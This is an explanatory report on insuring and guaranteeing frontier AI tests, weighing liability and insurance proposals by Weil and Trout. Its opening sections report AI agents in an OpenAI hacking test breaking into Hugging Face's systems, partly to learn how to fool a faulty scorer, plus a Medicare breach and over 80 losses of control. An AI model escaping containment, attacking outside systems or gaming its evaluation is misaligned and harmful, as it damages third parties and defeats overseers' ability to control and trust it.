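American insurers have covered nuclear reactors since the 1950s. Tests of the most capable AI models are much newer, but they have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that runs programs and uses websites to carry out a task over many steps.

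### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep each agent isolated from the others. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

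Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built this check, so the agents could have passed by cheating in a way they had already found. An insurer listing the dangers of this test beforehand would have had to foresee that faulty tasks could lead to an attack on an unrelated company.

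METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators relied on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these tools as often unreliable.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached partner or customer data. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

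The cost to Hugging Face is not publicly known. A company in its position has to replace credentials, search its systems for damage and warn anyone affected. A guarantee modelled on California's rule for self-driving cars might not have covered any of these costs, because a court might not treat copied data as damaged property.

### The Medicare breach and other losses of control

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

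This breach probably arose in OpenAI's testing or development, though that is less certain than for Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, cites several similar attacks as evidence of the danger from the company's testing and development. The passage lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" but does not name Medicare.

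A guarantee for tests pays only if a test caused the harm. But a developer's agents can do damage while the developer trains them, evaluates them or uses them for its own research, before any customer has access. A rule that covered only formal evaluations would leave out much of this. It would be simpler to cover everything a developer does with a model before releasing it.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is a large sample for estimating how often such incidents happen, but it is of little use for estimating how bad they can get. If OpenAI published the cost of each incident, and the costs followed the Pareto distribution used earlier, with an estimated exponent of 1.2 and a smallest loss of $1 million, 80 incidents would give a 95% range for the exponent of about 0.94 to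 1.46. A guarantee of about $300 million would cover 95% of the expected loss if the exponent were 1.46, but no finite guarantee would if it were 0.94, because the expected loss would then be infinite.

### What California is asking for

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance" because it puts infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking civil penalties.

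The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness, without the safeguards it builds into its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

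The remedies mostly concern OpenAI's future conduct, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim or reach a settlement to recover its costs. The complaint also describes a cost that guarantees would not normally cover. Governments and businesses may have to spend more on protecting their computers from other companies' experiments, even if nobody attacks them.

It is uncertain whether victims of an AI agent can win in court. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who must pay or how careful a developer has to be. When a customer uses an agent, the developer can blame the customer's instructions, and the customer can blame the model. In a test, the developer gives the instructions and runs the agents, which removes much of that dispute. Victims may still have to prove that the developer was careless.

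US policy currently relies heavily on such claims succeeding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Even if courts hold developers liable, compensation is limited to what a developer can pay.

### How large a loss could be

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the worst loss an AI test could cause. The closest comparisons are accidents and attacks that did not involve AI agents.

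In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with the NotPetya malware, which spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Agents that escaped from a hacking test could plausibly do harm on this scale if they disabled widely used software instead of copying data from one company.

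Physical attacks can cost much more. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a model in which an attack on US nuclear power plants releases a large amount of radioactive material and causes more than $240 billion in losses.

The harm from a biological accident has no obvious upper limit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* compares contamination that closes a laboratory with an infection that escapes from it. The infection can keep doing harm without any further action by the laboratory, and it can cross borders, so victims may not know which country's courts to use. One company may also supply the AI model, another make the biological material and a third run the experiment, and each could argue that another was better placed to prevent the accident. For a sense of scale, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence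 Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

| Event | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, large US companies only | $5.4 billion |
| NotPetya | $10 billion |
| Modelled attack on nuclear plants | Over $240 billion |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion |

These figures give the size of possible disasters but not the chance that an AI test would cause one. A regulator needs both numbers to calculate a guarantee amount.

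### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Carpenter and his co-authors proposed in August 2026 that the US government should have insurers estimate the cost of imagined AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government shares the largest losses. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual "data call", which works as follows:

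1. The Treasury describes one attack in detail, including the exact location and the buildings it would damage.
2. Insurers work out what the attack would cost, including property damage, lost business and disability claims.
3. They divide the total between themselves and the government under the programme's rules.
4. A contractor combines the answers and gives the Treasury totals that do not identify individual companies.

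All but the smallest insurers in this market have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that current analysis of AI risk is limited mainly by a failure to imagine possible disasters, because people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. They propose that one group keep inventing and refining disaster scenarios while underwriters estimate what each would cost.

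An AI disaster could be far larger than a terrorist attack, affect many countries and set off further disasters. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit accept that this may make the exercise hard to scale up, but they argue that insurers already have to think about many of the components, such as a huge cyber-attack or an epidemic. They also point out that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and insurers now sell cover for it throughout the United States. But the government promises to pay most of the extreme losses, so the success of terrorism insurance does not show that insurers could cover AI disasters alone.

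In the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate how much an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. In the earlier rocket test example, this would fill in the loss column but leave the probability column blank. An AI version would need probabilities from another source, probably engineers and safety researchers, who disagree widely.

The exercise would also have to cover harm to everyone, not only claims on existing policies, because an insurer whose policies exclude AI could correctly answer that the disaster would cost it nothing. Underwriters normally back their estimates with money, but here they would have none at stake. Even so, a few million dollars a year is a small price for these cost estimates, which nobody has now.

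### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Trout tested whether AI developers were judgment-proof by asking which of them could pay damages of $20 billion. He chose this figure because he considers it roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of the harm that AI might do. His figures date from mid-2025 or shortly before.

| Developer | Finances in Trout's test | Could it pay $20 billion? |
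|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; annualised revenue of $100 million; backed by Elon Musk | More likely than the other start-ups |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion | Only if investors provided more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion; annualised revenue of about $2 billion | Probably not, unless investors provided more money |
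| Mistral, Cohere | Revenue of about $30 million and $100 million | Very probably not |

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than the revenue of the past year.

The start-ups have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, Anthropic takes in $20 billion in about three and a half months, rather than the ten years it would have needed at the rate Trout used. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). xAI has become part of the much larger SpaceX, though SpaceX might not have to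 pay xAI's debts.

Anthropic could now pay some damages that would have ruined it a few years ago. It agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors and is paying it from its own funds. But a quarterly filing showed an operating loss of $567 million, which means its operating costs slightly exceeded its $17 billion in revenue. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor guide to the company's ability to pay.

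When Trout's test is redone with these numbers, it is much more plausible that Anthropic could survive a $20 billion judgment, because investors have more reason to rescue a business of this size. The same is probably true of OpenAI. Neither company could pay from profits, so both would depend on their cash and on investors willing to put in more after a disaster. Large technology companies would still pass the test.

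A loss as large as the $240 billion nuclear case might force even Alphabet or Microsoft to sell large parts of its business. A company that could pay only $20 billion would leave victims to bear more than nine tenths of the loss. Under the care model, that company would also stop spending on safety when another dollar could still prevent $12 of harm.

### Revenue, market value and what is left after a disaster

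People often judge a developer's ability to pay by its revenue, market value or assets. Only assets come close to measuring it, because victims can collect only from what the company still owns when they win their case. Revenue is the money that customers pay in a period, before costs, and market value is what investors think the company's future profits are worth.

In this invented example, a developer has $60 billion a year in revenue, about the same in costs, a market value of $500 billion and $30 billion in cash. One of its tests then causes a disaster with $20 billion of claims, which is one twenty-fifth of its market value.

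After the disaster, a regulator orders the company to shut down its models, and customers leave. Revenue stops, and the company's market value falls close to zero because investors no longer expect profits. Its $30 billion of cash would cover the victims' $20 billion of claims if they were the only creditors. But the company has also promised to rent computers for years, and its suppliers claim $70 billion for the broken contracts. The suppliers and victims have equal rights to the cash, so the victims receive a third of what they are owed, or about $6.7 billion.

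In its filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments under long-term contracts, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It would owe less than this if it failed, because suppliers could rent the same computers to someone else. But suppliers would find fewer renters after a disaster that frightened customers away from AI in general.

Trout points out that a start-up's other assets may not last long either. Much of its value lies in its software, brand and staff's knowledge, and California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Chips keep more of their value. Trout estimates that the 200,000 chips in xAI's first supercomputer were worth about $4 billion, but he could not determine whether xAI owned or rented them.

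Market value can still help pay for a disaster if the business survives. Investors might put another $20 billion into the developer in the example if they thought it could fix the fault and would then be worth $300 billion, but not if they expected a permanent ban. After Deepwater Horizon, BP could sell oilfields that were worth as much as before the explosion. A developer whose main asset is the model that caused the disaster has much less to sell.

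A regulator that accepts self-insurance from a developer should therefore look at the cash and other assets that would keep their value if the developer closed, minus what it would then owe suppliers and lenders. A valuation of several hundred billion dollars is not evidence that the developer can pay $20 billion.

Trout concludes that the race for customers is a bigger reason than inability to pay for developers taking too little care, because work on rare disasters brings a developer little advantage over its competitors. He thinks neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He cites reports that developers have rushed safety tests, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

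If Trout is right, a guarantee that a rich developer meets from its own funds would help victims more than it would change the developer's behaviour. But his argument depends partly on the size of the loss in his test. He finds that the best-known developers could probably pay $20 billion. They may still be unable to pay for a disaster ten times as costly.

### What insurance policies leave out

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. That would cover 1.5% of a $20 billion loss. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large as OpenAI's insurance.

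It isn't clear that the usual policies would pay for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Trout describes three kinds that developers tend to buy. Errors-and-omissions insurance may pay if a carelessly built agent gives wrong information or makes a bad transaction. General liability insurance may pay if an agent in a physical product injures someone. A few cyber policies may pay if an agent makes someone else's data breach worse. None of them obviously covers agents that attack a third party's computers during a test.

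Disasters are even less likely to be covered. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers also limit what they pay for a single error. If a policy has a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer owes at most $5 million for one data breach, even if it leads to 50 lawsuits.

Insurers are adding exclusions for AI. In late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, was preparing to offer insurers exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In 2026 more than 60 US property and casualty insurers asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions. In April 2026 The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

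Most of these exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI, not the developers that test it. Many current policies date from before the spread of generative AI and don't mention it, so they probably still cover many AI losses, but insurers can remove that cover at renewal. The victim of a test, such as a company in Hugging Face's position, might then no longer be insured against damage by someone else's AI and would have to rely on the developer to pay.

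The insurers' caution is understandable. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine conditions insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. Insurers don't know how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will happen, and they can't see how a customer uses and controls its AI.

### How much cover insurers could supply

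Some insurers sell cover that explicitly includes AI, but CSIS found that the maximum is $25 million to $50 million per customer. At that size, an insurer has little reason to inspect a test thoroughly. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models while investigating the Hugging Face attack, in addition to its staff's time. An insurer that spent $400,000 on an inspection under a $50 million policy would recover the money only if the inspection cut the chance of a full payout by at least 0.8 percentage points.

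Other industries can buy much more cover. Trout finds that the largest property and casualty policies, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, are worth a few billion dollars each. A company with several policies may have total cover in the low tens of billions, the basis for his $20 billion limit. Insurers reached these sums after decades of experience with aircraft and reactors, but have no comparable experience with AI agents.

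US property and casualty insurers have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is what they own minus what they owe, but it already supports their existing policies. Trout estimates from premiums that insurers have promised a total of $30 trillion to $45 trillion under those policies, or roughly $27 to $41 for every dollar of surplus. They can promise this much because houses, cars and factories rarely suffer losses all at once.

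AI could weaken that assumption. CSIS warns that one failure in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses to unrelated customers at once. A test could also cause simultaneous losses if agents disabled a cloud service that many businesses rely on. If 100,000 insured businesses each lost $1 million, the total would be $100 billion, or about 9% of the surplus. Insurers together could pay that, but those with many affected customers might fail. Losses in the $240 billion nuclear case would use up more than a fifth of the surplus.

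Trout therefore distinguishes between what insurers could cover in principle and what they would sell to AI developers without help. He expects that private insurers won't supply cover much above $500 million, and he has proposed a mandate to increase the supply. His employer sells AI insurance and could gain customers from such a law. The current market partly supports his estimate, since OpenAI's reported $300 million is already at least six times the largest limit specialist insurers offer. A $500 million policy would cover a fortieth of the loss in Trout's test.

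## How much frontier AI developers should guarantee: the proposals

No law appears to require a frontier AI developer to provide a financial guarantee before it tests a model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Cristian Trout have each proposed a guarantee in the form of compulsory insurance. Weil's proposal would cover losses insurers can afford, while Trout's would cover the catastrophes they usually exclude.

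### Cover that grows with dangerous capabilities

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises a talk Weil gave at Harvard in February 2026. He argued for strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages to address uninsurable risks.

Such a requirement would resemble the scale for offshore wells, but the amount would depend on a model's abilities instead of a well's worst-case spill. To illustrate with invented figures, a developer might guarantee $50 million for a model that cannot break into well-defended computers, $500 million for one that can, and $2 billion for one that could also help someone make a biological weapon.

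But nobody knows for certain what a new model can do until someone tests it, and the test itself may be dangerous, as it was for Hugging Face. A regulator would therefore need to set a provisional amount for the first tests, perhaps one step above the amount for the developer's previous model, and could change it after seeing the results.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that insurers would also judge developers more honestly than auditors paid by the developers. Several recent bills rely on private organisations to certify that a developer manages its risks well. The developer usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a lenient certifier gets more business, as lenient credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it loses its own money if it approves a dangerous developer.

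Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would assess the developers. He says neither government task requires judging which models are safe. This is hard to reconcile with a minimum that rises with dangerous capabilities, because someone has to measure those capabilities. Independent evaluators could do it, but if developers chose and paid them, Weil's objection to paid auditors would apply to the evaluators too.

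Weil gives no dollar amount. He wants the requirement to cover only the "insurable layer", meaning harm that private capital can pay for. He expects competition to keep premiums close to the true risk, since an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. He does not expect this to work for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

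In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gave the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $7.5 million per death, one of the figures the FAA's committee considered for rocket launches, the harm would be $7.5 trillion. That is almost seven times the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers.

Weil argues that pricing the insurable layer would still reduce the larger risk, because many precautions prevent both small and large losses. Better containment during a test, for example, could prevent either a minor break-in or a disaster. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

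That oversight would need to cover a lot, because some precautions help only against catastrophes. Removing information about dangerous viruses from a model's training data would prevent few ordinary claims, so an insurer that covered only ordinary claims would have little reason to ask for it.

### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

Trout (2024) bases his first plan in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* on the rules for nuclear power. The plan would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological or nuclear), or what the event damaged (such as critical infrastructure).

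The developer's liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning only the developer would have to pay, even if a customer or supplier had contributed to the accident. Insurers could then commit all their available money to the developer's policy instead of splitting it among several companies' policies for the same event.

Finally, the law would cap the developer's liability. Trout argues that without a cap, premiums would be too high for anyone to pay. He adds that a cap well above what a developer could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would still increase the money available. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would just make them do less.

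The care model from earlier partly supports him. Suppose a developer that could pay any sum might cause a $400 billion disaster, and care reduces the chance of this as in the main example. A $200 billion cap would lower the developer's spending on care from $60 million to $53 million, and raise the total cost of care plus expected harm only from $70 million to $73 million. But if the disaster cost $16 trillion, one estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States, the same cap would raise the total from $107 million to $853 million.

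The $200 billion is a liability cap, not a guarantee amount, and Trout's 2024 paper gives no separate figure for the insurance. Trout later thought commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, a tenth of the cap. A developer with $30 billion in assets and a $2 billion policy could pay at most $32 billion, so a liability at the cap would leave $168 billion unpaid.

Trout also argues that insurance should be compulsory for rich developers. The most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, because they are the most willing to press ahead. Their founders can dismiss a disaster that may never happen, but they would have to take account of a premium due this year.

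### A broad mandate or a narrow one

In his 2025 article, Trout compared two ways to design an insurance requirement. One, a broad mandate, would require many developers, and many businesses that use their models, to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. It would let insurers exclude catastrophes and let companies use captive insurers.

He expects that insurers would compete to sell this cover but would do little to reduce risk. They would make some effort to set prices in advance, then mostly wait to see what claims arrived. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes, as they do now. The largest developers would insure themselves through insurance companies they own, known as captives.

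Trout prefers an insurance mandate that applies only to the few developers at the frontier. They would have to carry a minimum of about $2 billion in cover for specified catastrophes, including those that insurers normally exclude. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating and could not be a captive.

The ban on captives puts an outsider's money at risk and also protects smaller developers. If Google and Microsoft could meet the requirement through their own captives, a smaller developer might be the only one looking for a $2 billion policy, and few insurers would enter a market for one customer.

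It is unclear who would sell such a policy. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that some would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but he expects cover to become unavailable well below $2 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. A $2 billion requirement that took effect now might therefore stop frontier testing altogether, which Trout does not want.

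Trout's solution is for developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they refused, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price. Trout prefers a mutual because its members pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another. Nuclear operators monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

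A mutual of AI developers would start with very little money. If five developers each bought a $2 billion policy for an annual premium of 10% of the limit, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year, so one full payout would use up two years of premiums. It would need capital from its members or cover from other insurers before it could promise any payout. The members might also all lose customers after a disaster, just when the mutual needed more money from them.

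### When the duty would start

| Proposal | Amount | Harms covered | Who may insure | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | No fixed sum; rises with dangerous capabilities | Harm that private capital can pay for | Licensed, solvent insurers | Covers all the developer's operations, including before release |
| Trout, 2024 | Liability cap of around $200 billion; no separate sum for insurance | Critical AI Occurrences | A pool of insurers or a mutual | No stage specified |
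| Trout, 2025, broad mandate | About $100 million | Many kinds, but insurers may exclude catastrophes | Any insurer, including a captive | No stage specified |
| Trout, 2025, narrow mandate | $2 billion or more | Specified catastrophes | Highly rated insurers, but no captives | When a company becomes a frontier developer |

None of these proposals sets a separate amount for tests. Weil's plan deals with testing most directly, because each policy would last a year and cover everything the developer does. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights so that anyone could run it, or found capabilities beyond those already evaluated.

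An insurer should probably add tests in which the developer removes a model's usual safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI removed them before the attack on Hugging Face. The insurer would also need to know about such a test beforehand, since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in only eight days after the test began.

A duty that began only at release would not cover the Hugging Face attack and probably not the Medicare breach, but which harms the duty covers matters as much as when it starts. Hugging Face would have received nothing under Trout's narrow mandate unless its losses counted as a catastrophe. Trout accepts this because he thinks insurance corrects developers' incentives most where the possible loss is extreme. OpenAI could pay for a small break-in itself, but a start-up might not be able to. A low guarantee like California's for self-driving cars could cover those cases if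 it included damage to computer systems and data.

### How much of the loss each amount would cover

The table gives a rough test of these amounts, using the earlier Pareto example in which the smallest loss is $1 million and the exponent is 1.2. It also compares each amount with a severe AI event that causes about $100 billion of direct losses. This event is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it comes from an industry report described in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

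| Amount | Incidents that exceed it | Expected loss left unpaid | Share of a $100 billion loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 250 | 33% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 1 in 1,700 | 24% | 0.5% |
| $2 billion | 1 in 9,100 | 18% | 2% |
| $20 billion | 1 in 145,000 | 11% | 20% |
| $200 billion | 1 in 2.3 million | 7% | 100% |

All five amounts would easily cover a typical loss, $1.8 million in this example, but all would leave more than 5% of the expected loss unpaid. Trout's narrow mandate requires 20 times as much cover as the broad one, but only reduces the unpaid share from 33% to 18%.

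The result again depends on the exponent. If the exponent were 1.5, the broad mandate would leave 7% unpaid and the narrow one 1.5%, so $100 million might be almost enough. If it were 1.1, the two mandates would leave 57% and 43% unpaid, respectively.

If a regulator instead adopted the FAA's target for rockets, a one-in-ten-million chance that harm to the public exceeds the guarantee, the amount would depend on how often AI tests cause incidents. The guarantee would have to be about $2.2 billion, close to Trout's figure, if one test in 1,000 caused an incident, and $100 billion if one in ten did. OpenAI has counted more than 80 losses of control, but without the number of tests, it is impossible to tell which rate is closer to the real one.

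A larger policy would also give the insurer more reason to inspect. If an inspection cost $400,000 and cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.002 to 0.0018, it would save the insurer $20,000 in expected payouts under a $100 million policy. Under a $2 billion policy, it would save $400,000, equal to the cost of the inspection.

Trout's $2 billion, like the ceilings for rockets and reactors, is in the range of the largest policies that insurers sell to other industries. It is not an estimate of the harm that a test could do. On Shavell's analysis, the best minimum also depends on how valuable the tests are, which neither Weil nor Trout estimates.

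CSIS describes another rough proposal from a July 2026 report, whose 37 authors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would add an amount in the low tens of billions. The private layer is about as much as Trout expects insurers to sell, so it might be available sooner than a $2 billion policy.

### What happened with cyber insurance

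In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make most AI systems safer. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have had more than two decades to try.

For most of that time, companies did not have to report attacks unless the attackers stole personal data, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. Criminals also kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

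Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its defences. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

Insurers also lacked good evidence about which defences worked best. The lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes kept findings out of the record in case a victim sued. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise protect developers from lawsuits without preventing much harm. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require developers to report risks and incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

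Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even a crude premium can help. A premium that rises with how widely a developer deploys its models gives the developer a reason to deploy less, although being more careful would not lower the premium. In Shavell's model too, an insurer that cannot observe how careful the insured is can still deter projects that are not worth their risk.

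Trout adds that cyber insurers have improved and now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require certain defences, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could also have experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to failure. By the 1970s, with very little data, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in 400 years of running a reactor. This turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years.

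Trout's figures on cyber insurers' profits are weaker evidence. In 2017 claims used up only 32.4% of cyber premiums, even though the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion of insured losses. This shows that insurers charged enough to survive a bad year, but not that their customers became safer. Trout treats a figure below 40% as a sign that insurers may be charging too much.

The narrow mandate would avoid some of the problems with cyber insurance. An insurer with five customers and $2 billion at stake on each can afford to have engineers assess the risks instead of relying on questionnaires, and if it is the only insurer, a developer cannot leave for a less demanding one. But the insurer would still have to inspect a technology that changes much faster than nuclear reactors do, and most of the people who understand that technology work for the developers.

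### What the requirement would cost

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability for companies that sell AI because people would pay twice for the same protection. Suppose an AI product injures someone whose health insurance covers the hospital bill. Under strict liability, the company also has to insure against that bill, and it passes the cost on to customers in higher prices. Geistfeld argues that this extra cost could exceed the benefit of fewer accidents.

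The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to customers. A guarantee for catastrophes would duplicate less insurance, because victims' own policies often exclude nuclear accidents and may soon exclude AI. Many victims would also not be customers, so they would not have paid for the developer's insurance through its prices. Some duplication would remain because health and life insurers would still pay for many of the injuries and deaths.

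The premiums could ruin small developers. At 6% to 10% of the limit, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. That is at least as much as the French developer Mistral's revenue in Trout's 2025 figures, but no more than 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Trout would apply the mandate only to the largest developers or make the required cover rise with a developer's activity.

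Weil takes a harsher view. He thinks the system is working when a developer cannot afford the premium for an activity, because the premium steers it away from activities that do more harm than good. That is right only if the premium is close to the expected harm. If the chance of a full payout on the $500 million policy were 0.2% a year, the expected payout would be $1 million, and the other $29 million to $49 million of the premium would cover the insurer's uncertainty, capital, costs and profit. Premiums that high could shut out a developer whose work was well worth its risk.

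Weil accepts that insurers would charge extra for uncertainty when they have no record of losses. He points out that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had such records, and argues that the surcharge would encourage developers to open their work to inspection. That argument depends on insurers being able to tell from an inspection whether a developer is safe, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt.

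### The law at the end of 2026

Compulsory insurance also does little if developers do not owe damages. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Liability and Insurance Comments* to a group advising California on frontier AI. If the law shields developers from claims, their premiums stop reflecting the harm they do.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

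According to PPC Land (2026), the bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If Illinois had combined this bill with Trout's $2 billion mandate, the insurance policy would have paid nothing after a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness.

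OpenAI supported the bill, and one of its staff testified that state laws could help if they moved towards a common federal system. Anthropic opposed it. In April the sponsor said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers.

In July Illinois enacted a frontier AI law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law limits the penalty to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, and the penalty does not compensate the victims.

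The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the federal government license private organisations to assess the largest developers. These are companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from developing or using a model as well as from releasing it, so it would apply to tests.

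Weil says that adding compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act would take only an amendment. The amendment would have to resolve a conflict, because the bill requires assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a mutual owned by AI developers could hardly do that. Congress could let the mutual provide the insurance and have someone else do the official assessment.

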